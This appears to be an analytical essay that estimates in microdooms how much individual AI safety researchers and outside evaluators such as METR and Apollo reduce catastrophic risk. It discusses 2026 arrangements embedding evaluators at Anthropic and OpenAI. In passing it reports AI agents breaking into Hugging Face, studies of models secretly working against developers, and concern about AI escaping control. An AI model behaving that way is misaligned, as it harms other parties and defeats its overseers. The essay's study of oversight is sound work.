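The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 300,000, and even the highest is about 1 in 3,500. Nobody measured how much the field reduces the risk, which is the number that matters most.

### What the next researcher adds

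Some of these figures, like Salamon's lives per dollar, are averages and don't show what one more person would add. A commenter raised this with Taylor, arguing that 500 researchers surely have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 have. Taylor agreed and added a correction in which each extra researcher adds slightly less than the one before. The rate of decline depends on how much a field half the size would achieve. If half the field would achieve 80% as much as the whole, the next researcher adds only 18% of the average. A field of 1,000 with a 10% chance of averting an otherwise certain disaster would then average 100 microdooms per person, but the next person would add about 18.

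The commenter's own suggestion was to assume that each doubling of the field's total effort reduces the risk by some fixed percentage, perhaps 5–10%. The student used the lower figure in 2026. If r is the present risk, d the fraction removed by each doubling, and the field grows from N₀ to N₁, the reduction is

r × (1 − (1 − d)^k), where k = log₂(N₁ / N₀)

Suppose the risk is 20%, there are 1,000 researchers, and each doubling of their number removes 5% of the risk. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 is 0.00144 of a doubling, so one more researcher averts about 15 microdooms. If each doubling removes 10%, the figure is about 30.

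The same formula works for a team. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 researchers belong to one organisation. Without them the field would have 950 people and the risk would be 20.08%, so the team's contribution is about 0.08 percentage points. It depends heavily on how many others there are:

| Size of the field | One more researcher averts | A team of 50 within the field averts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 147 microdooms | 1.05 percentage points |
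| 1,000 | 15 microdooms | 0.08 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.5 microdooms | 0.007 percentage points |

Under these assumptions, an organisation in a field of 1,000 people would therefore have to supply nearly half of the field's effort to have a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe, or a little over a quarter if each doubling removes 10% of the risk. The technical teams in McAleese's list are far smaller. The biggest, at the UK's AI Security Institute, has 50 people, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has 31.

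An organisation whose work is unusually good can still claim more impact than its headcount suggests. The commenter meant doublings of effort adjusted for quality, so a team of 50 that is ten times as productive as average counts as 500 people. But such a claim needs separate evidence that the team is that productive.

Another commenter doubted that any smooth curve could describe research. Someone might think that one brilliant researcher is a hundred times better than everyone else and still could never make AI safe alone, but that an organisation built around such people could. Under the doubling formula, multiplying the field by a hundred lowers a 20% risk only to about 14%. If success needs a critical mass of the right people, the formula underestimates the contribution of whoever completes that mass and overestimates the contribution of everyone in a field that never reaches it. The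 formula is best seen as an average over many possible curves, and it suits a newcomer who has no idea which of them is right.

### Early organisations and replaceable researchers

With diminishing returns, the first people in a field appear to do most of the good. If a field has grown to 1,000 people and the risk is now 20%, the formula implies a starting risk of 33%, assuming it applies all the way down to a single researcher. The first 50 people would have reduced the risk to 25%, and the other 950 would have reduced it to 20%.

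The first organisation's existence again makes a difference of only 0.08 percentage points, not eight. If it had never existed, some of the later researchers would have done the early work, because the easiest and most useful problems would still have been there, and the field would have ended up with 950 people instead of 1,000.

But the first organisation may be the reason many of the others came. McAleese estimates that the number of technical researchers grows by 21% a year. Suppose that, without the first organisation, the field would have started a year later and then grown at the same rate. At the deadline it would have about 826 people instead of 1,000, and the risk would be 0.28 percentage points higher. A year's head start therefore reduces the risk more than three times as much as 50 researchers do. This is probably the strongest argument for an early group such as MIRI, so long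 as the people it attracted did not raise the risk, but it rests on a guess about when others would have started.

Replaceability affects individuals more directly. If a researcher takes a job that somebody equally good would have filled, the field gains nothing from the choice. Applying the student's 30% would reduce 15 microdooms to between four and five. Part of the evidence offered for that figure was that applications to MATS, a large training programme, were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. This gap seems to support a lower figure, because if applicants multiply faster than jobs, each job is easier to fill without any particular applicant. The gap is a better argument for starting an organisation that can employ more of the applicants.

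The effect of a hire also depends on what the rejected applicant does next. If they find another safety job, the field still gains a person. But they might join a team that makes AI more powerful, in which case hiring them would also have kept them from that work. Taylor thought replaceability was less of a worry in AI safety than in most careers because the field had so much room to grow. This was more plausible in 2022, when the field had 400 people.

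### Low-risk and high-risk worlds

All these calculations use a single figure for the risk. In 2022 Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued that a single figure hides what we most need to know. He wrote this for a contest in which the Future Fund, a foundation, offered prizes for essays that changed its estimates of AI risk.

Bates asked 42 readers of forums interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by drawing one answer at random for every step and multiplying the answers together. He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens.

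Low draws have more effect than high ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and no later step can make up for the 10%, because even a step at 100% leaves the product unchanged. So about half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, while around one in twenty put the risk at 50% or more. The arithmetic mean of the forecasts was 9.65%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, because he used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low forecasts much more weight. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but might live in one where it is terrifying, and that funders should spend far more on finding out which.

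Several readers objected to the 1.6%. One, who worked for the foundation but did not judge the prize, gave the example of a gamble with a 1% chance of winning in one world and a 49% chance in another, where both worlds are equally likely. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn down a good bet. Bates replied that his essay was about the whole distribution and that he was not strongly attached to either average. But the ordinary average is the right one for a decision that depends only on whether the catastrophe happens.

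Drawing the answer for each step from a different person also lowered the result. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the ordinary average was 17.3%. People who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, and mixing their answers removes this correlation. Bates acknowledged that correlated answers were the most serious weakness of his method.

His general point survives these objections if research is more useful in some worlds than in others. One commenter suggested that effort might follow an S-shaped curve, so that it achieves little when success is almost certain or almost impossible. A simple version is that a programme of research raises the odds of safety by 10%, whatever they were before:

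| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 18.5% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 78.4% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.10 |

Someone who is sure that the risk is 50% should expect the programme to avert 2.4 percentage points of it. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99% also puts the overall risk at 50%, but should expect a reduction of only about 0.1 points. The two would accept the same bets on whether humanity survives, but the first should value the research 25 times as much. One speaker on AI risk calls cases between these extremes "tightrope scenarios", and advises people who work on safety to plan mostly as if they were in one.

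The doubling formula gives a different answer. If each doubling removes 5% of the risk in every world, the expected reduction is 5% of the average risk, however much the risk varies between worlds. This is reasonable when the risk is low or moderate. But reducing a 99% risk by 5% of its value would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to about 6%, which seems too much to expect from doubling the effort on a nearly hopeless problem. The S-shaped curve is more plausible in worlds that dangerous, much as in the earlier example where an organisation achieves far less in hard worlds than in easy ones.

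Bates's survey can't show how likely the different worlds are. A respondent may answer 50% because they think the outcome is still open, or because they can't tell whether the problem is trivial or hopeless. Only the second reason implies the kind of spread across worlds that makes research less useful.

Some people may also be able to change which world we are in. Suppose AI will be safe if only a few well-funded companies can build it, because they can all afford safety teams, and disastrous if anybody can. Technical research then achieves little in either world, but a policy that restricts the technology to those companies could move us from the dangerous world to the safe one. A group that works on such policies shouldn't treat the probability of each world as fixed.

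### Averting doom and the probability of doom

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (24 April 2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that whether somebody is facing a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that they make a difference, not on p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that the danger is likely, as defenders of AI safety often do.

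In Thornley's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. Thornley is right that handing over the wallet would be just as foolish as in the original story, because although the probability of hell is 50%, the stranger is almost certainly lying. A high estimate of AI risk, like Fermi's ten per cent, is only the first of the probabilities needed to estimate an organisation's chance of averting a catastrophe.

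He still thinks that AI safety passes the test. He writes that the outcome is undecided and that his readers, who are at most about four links away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, can influence them through other people.

A short chain makes influence possible but not likely. If each person has a 10% chance of persuading the next, a message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through four steps. If the resulting decision has a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe, the person who started the chain has averted one microdoom. Millions of other people are equally close to the president, and many of them are asking for something else.

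A reader replied that policymakers are reasonably easy to meet, especially for affluent and educated people who might become donors, and that one conversation with a policymaker does far more than almost any other action. It is credible that policymakers are this accessible, but a meeting is weak evidence that anyone's decision will change. Another reader asked Thornley for his estimate of the probability. In his post, he gives no number and writes only that the probability is far higher than one in "a bajillion".

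Other replies disputed who the argument was for. When *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* appeared on LessWrong, one commenter said that people usually mention the high risk when they discuss what a society or government should do. A government can probably reduce a large risk if it tries, so the high probability of doom is then a good answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging. Thornley agreed, but said he had mostly heard the argument used to reassure individuals worried about their choice of career. For an individual, the assumption that they can probably reduce the risk is too doubtful to leave unstated.

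Another reply was that small contributions add up. If a huge number of people each face the stranger's offer, and their wallets together would decide everyone's fate, they should all pay, even though each wallet changes almost nothing. This applies Yudkowsky's argument about dollars and whole routes to people. It works if the total effect is large, but multiplying one person's effect by the number of people doesn't give the total. Ten thousand recruits at 15 microdooms each would appear to cut the risk by 15 percentage points, but under the doubling formula, going from 1,000 researchers to 11,000 cuts it by only 3.3 points.

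That is still a great deal, and people act on much smaller probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* uses the example of airline safety. An engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights, and any one precaution, such as a pre-flight briefing, prevents only a fraction of those crashes. Yet nobody thinks pilots are unreasonable to take such precautions. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses 15 in a million merely because it is small. But airlines make millions of flights a year and can learn from the crashes which precautions work, whereas a researcher trying to avert an existential catastrophe has no such record.

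## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

Groups that evaluate AI models publish dated reports, and AI companies respond publicly to some of them. We can therefore check some of the steps between an organisation's work and a safer outcome.

The best-documented example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free access to their models. To avert a catastrophe at one of these companies, METR has to get access to the relevant evidence, find the danger and publish its findings. The company then has to make a decision it would not otherwise have made, the decision has to change how it develops AI, and the change has to prevent the catastrophe.

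### Who gets in, and what they can publish

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

Six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

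Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, since a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

In September, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes what each will do. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.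 Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk freely only to employees the company has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

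METR's most important findings so far came from earlier projects with weaker publication rights. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) allowed Anthropic to block the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing.

| Arrangement | People | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October | 3 authors | Everything |
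| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | 6 | Narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI, announced in November | 6 | Confidential information on request, and employees' remarks that nobody has confirmed |

OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But the evidence behind a conclusion may be confidential, so readers could be unable to check the conclusion.

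### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR's estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI keeps speeding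 up AI research, people will have less time to notice dangers and fix them.

Anthropic already knew much of this. In August it had written in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic had also published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's number was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

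Outsiders learned more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed.

But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Readers therefore depend largely on METR's judgement. If a reader thinks a careful team would report a doubling in one out of ten cases where there wasn't one, METR's report can raise that reader's odds of a doubling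 by a factor of ten at most.

### Did the finding change a decision?

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

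METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the new assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic then announced that it had, but this sequence of events alone does not show that METR prompted the announcement.

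McCandlish's statement of 5 November weakens the inference. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic planned to report in the coming weeks on where it stood against its policy. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a separate reason to tell investors about its risks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an announcement by 10 November was 60% likely if METR had influenced the company and 40% likely if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the timing raises a 20% probability of influence to only 27%.

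The five-day gap may also be the wrong period to examine, because METR had worked with Anthropic's staff since 12 August and gave the company its full report, about 100 pages long, before publishing. Any change of mind could have come in September, and the plan that McCandlish described might itself be a result. The filing's wording doesn't settle whether METR influenced Anthropic. It mentions the "overall rate of progress", which METR had measured, but puts Anthropic's expectations about future models first.

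A draft of Anthropic's decision from before METR's work would be better evidence, because we could compare it with the final version. So would minutes in which the decision-makers gave METR's findings as a reason. A decision that went against the company's own earlier analysis would also be persuasive.

An earlier case comes closer to this. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text, so it published its original review, an updated review written for the expected changes, and an appendix on the differences between the two. Readers can compare these with the two versions of the risk report to see which passages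 changed after METR objected.

The revision would be good evidence that METR can change a document. But it gave Anthropic no reason to develop its models differently, because METR agreed, partly based on later evidence, that the risk was very low.

### From a decision to a safer outcome

Even a decision that METR clearly caused might not change development, because AI companies write their own safety policies and can rewrite them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an example from May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety requirements, including warning signs, by the time its models reached the third. It then released a model under the third level without publishing those warning signs. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one defined the capabilities that would trigger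 the fourth level.

Companies have also changed their development for reasons that had little to do with METR's assessment. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning after a wave of incidents with misbehaving AI systems. On 12 September, nearly eight weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The incidents probably did more to prompt these responses than any evaluator did, although METR also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and may have made that incident harder to ignore.

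A change at one company may not avert the catastrophe either, because if that company slows down alone, a competitor may build the same dangerous system a few months later. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express.

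Here are illustrative probabilities for the whole chain. They are invented, and each assumes that the earlier links hold:

| Link | Probability | Averting probability if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Without METR, a company that admits it would cause a catastrophe | 20% | 0.17% |
| METR gets access to the relevant evidence | 60% | 0.06% |
| METR recognises the danger in time | 40% | 0.08% |
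| METR can publish enough to convince people | 70% | 0.05% |
| The company makes a decision it would not otherwise have made | 10% | 0.34% |
| The decision changes how it trains or releases models | 50% | 0.07% |
| The change prevents the catastrophe | 20% | 0.17% |

The product is about 0.034%, or 336 microdooms. The company's decision matters most. If that link were certain, the result would be ten times higher, whereas perfect access, perfect detection and full publication would together raise it only to 0.2%. For METR to have a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe, the last three links would have to multiply to about 30% instead of 1%, or roughly two in three for each.

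The links aren't independent, so better access may be worth more than the table shows. An evaluator who has read the company's internal messages could make a more convincing case to its leaders, which would also raise the probability of the decision link.

How careful a company is also affects several links. Suppose half of the companies are careful, with a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe and a 30% chance of acting on METR's warning. The rest are careless, with a 35% risk and a 2% chance of acting. The average chance of acting on a warning is then 16%, but it falls to 5.5% when each company is weighted by its risk of causing a catastrophe. METR's good experiences with companies that invite it in are a poor guide to how a careless company would respond, and a careless company may not let it in at all.

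METR can also affect the outcome without persuading a company. METR says it gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. A government that learns from METR that AI progress has doubled might impose limits on every developer, which would deal with the competitor problem. The table omits this route, which could easily be the more important one.

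### Would somebody else have done it?

Groups other than METR could also give a warning. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage in July 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4. At Anthropic, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also work as evaluators. Demand for such work no longer depends on METR, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

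People can learn some of this without special access. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration, driven by models trained to reason, in three of the four measures it examined. In July 2026 the METR researcher Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's published figures to argue that AI was plausibly more than doubling the productivity of the company's researchers, though others at METR disagreed. Kwa didn't have the internal data that his colleagues later saw, but arguments like his can't replace benchmark scores for unreleased models.

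If another group would have given the same warning in time in half of the cases, the probability that METR averts an existential catastrophe falls from 0.034% to 0.017%. Half may be too high for now, because METR is the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

A proposed law could make METR much easier to replace. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These powers would address the weakest link in the table, because a company could no longer ignore a warning. But the draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so METR's work would matter most before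 then. If the government later adopted METR's methods, METR would deserve some credit for what the official evaluators achieved.

### How evaluators could raise the risk

Evaluators might also cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without them, for example by making a dangerous company look safe. NDTV reports that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down. If governments believe this, they may not intervene.

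Even a small effect of this kind would cancel METR's benefit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a government would, without evaluators, step in and prevent a catastrophe. If METR's presence led the government not to act in one in 150 of those cases, the causing probability would be 0.033%, about the same as the averting probability in the table.

METR's record reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. It rejected Anthropic's evidence in the review of the February report, and in November it said that the August report had understated the acceleration. An organisation that only wanted to reassure people would have done neither. But both times METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, and a politician may remember only that. Cotra warns that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring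 whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

This risk is greater for narrow assessments than for broad ones. None of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out, but the public may hear only that four independent groups are working inside the company.

Evaluators could also speed up AI development. Goodfire's work at OpenAI includes debugging training runs, which may make models more capable as well as safer. Published evidence about what speeds up research could help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. If each extra year before advanced AI arrives lowers the risk by one percentage point, as in the earlier example about MIRI, then each day of delay averts about 27 microdooms. METR's 336 microdooms equal about 12 days of delay, so its work would do more harm than good if it brought dangerous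 AI forward by two weeks.

### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

The same dispute applies even more to a company's own staff. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

There is a good case for leaving. A respected safety team helps a company recruit, reassures governments and customers, and often makes the product more reliable. By the last section's estimate, adding one safety researcher to a field of 1,000 averts about 15 microdooms. If each day that advanced AI arrives sooner adds 27 microdooms, a researcher whose presence brought it forward by 13 hours would cancel out that benefit. MIRI's influence on the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI shows that people who worry about a technology can still hasten it.

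The usual argument for staying at an AI company is that researchers are replaceable. If one resigns and somebody less careful takes the job, the company becomes less safe without slowing down. The argument is weak if the replacement would be nearly as careful, because staying then does little good.

A better reason to stay is that outside evaluators need help from people inside the company. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni, another safety researcher at OpenAI, saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. If every employee like them had left in the spring, the investigators would have had fewer people willing to explain what had happened.

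OpenAI then fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. Employees who saw this may now be more cautious with evaluators. But the firings also freed the three to criticise the November agreements publicly, which gave outsiders a much clearer idea of what the assessors would not see.

The value of staying at an AI company depends on what the person can do there. Someone who can delay an unsafe release, or give evaluators evidence they would otherwise miss, may reduce the risk even while helping the company's reputation. The case for staying is much weaker for someone whose work mostly makes the models easier to sell. Resigning has more effect when many people leave together and say why, because a company can quickly replace one researcher who leaves quietly, but not a whole team.
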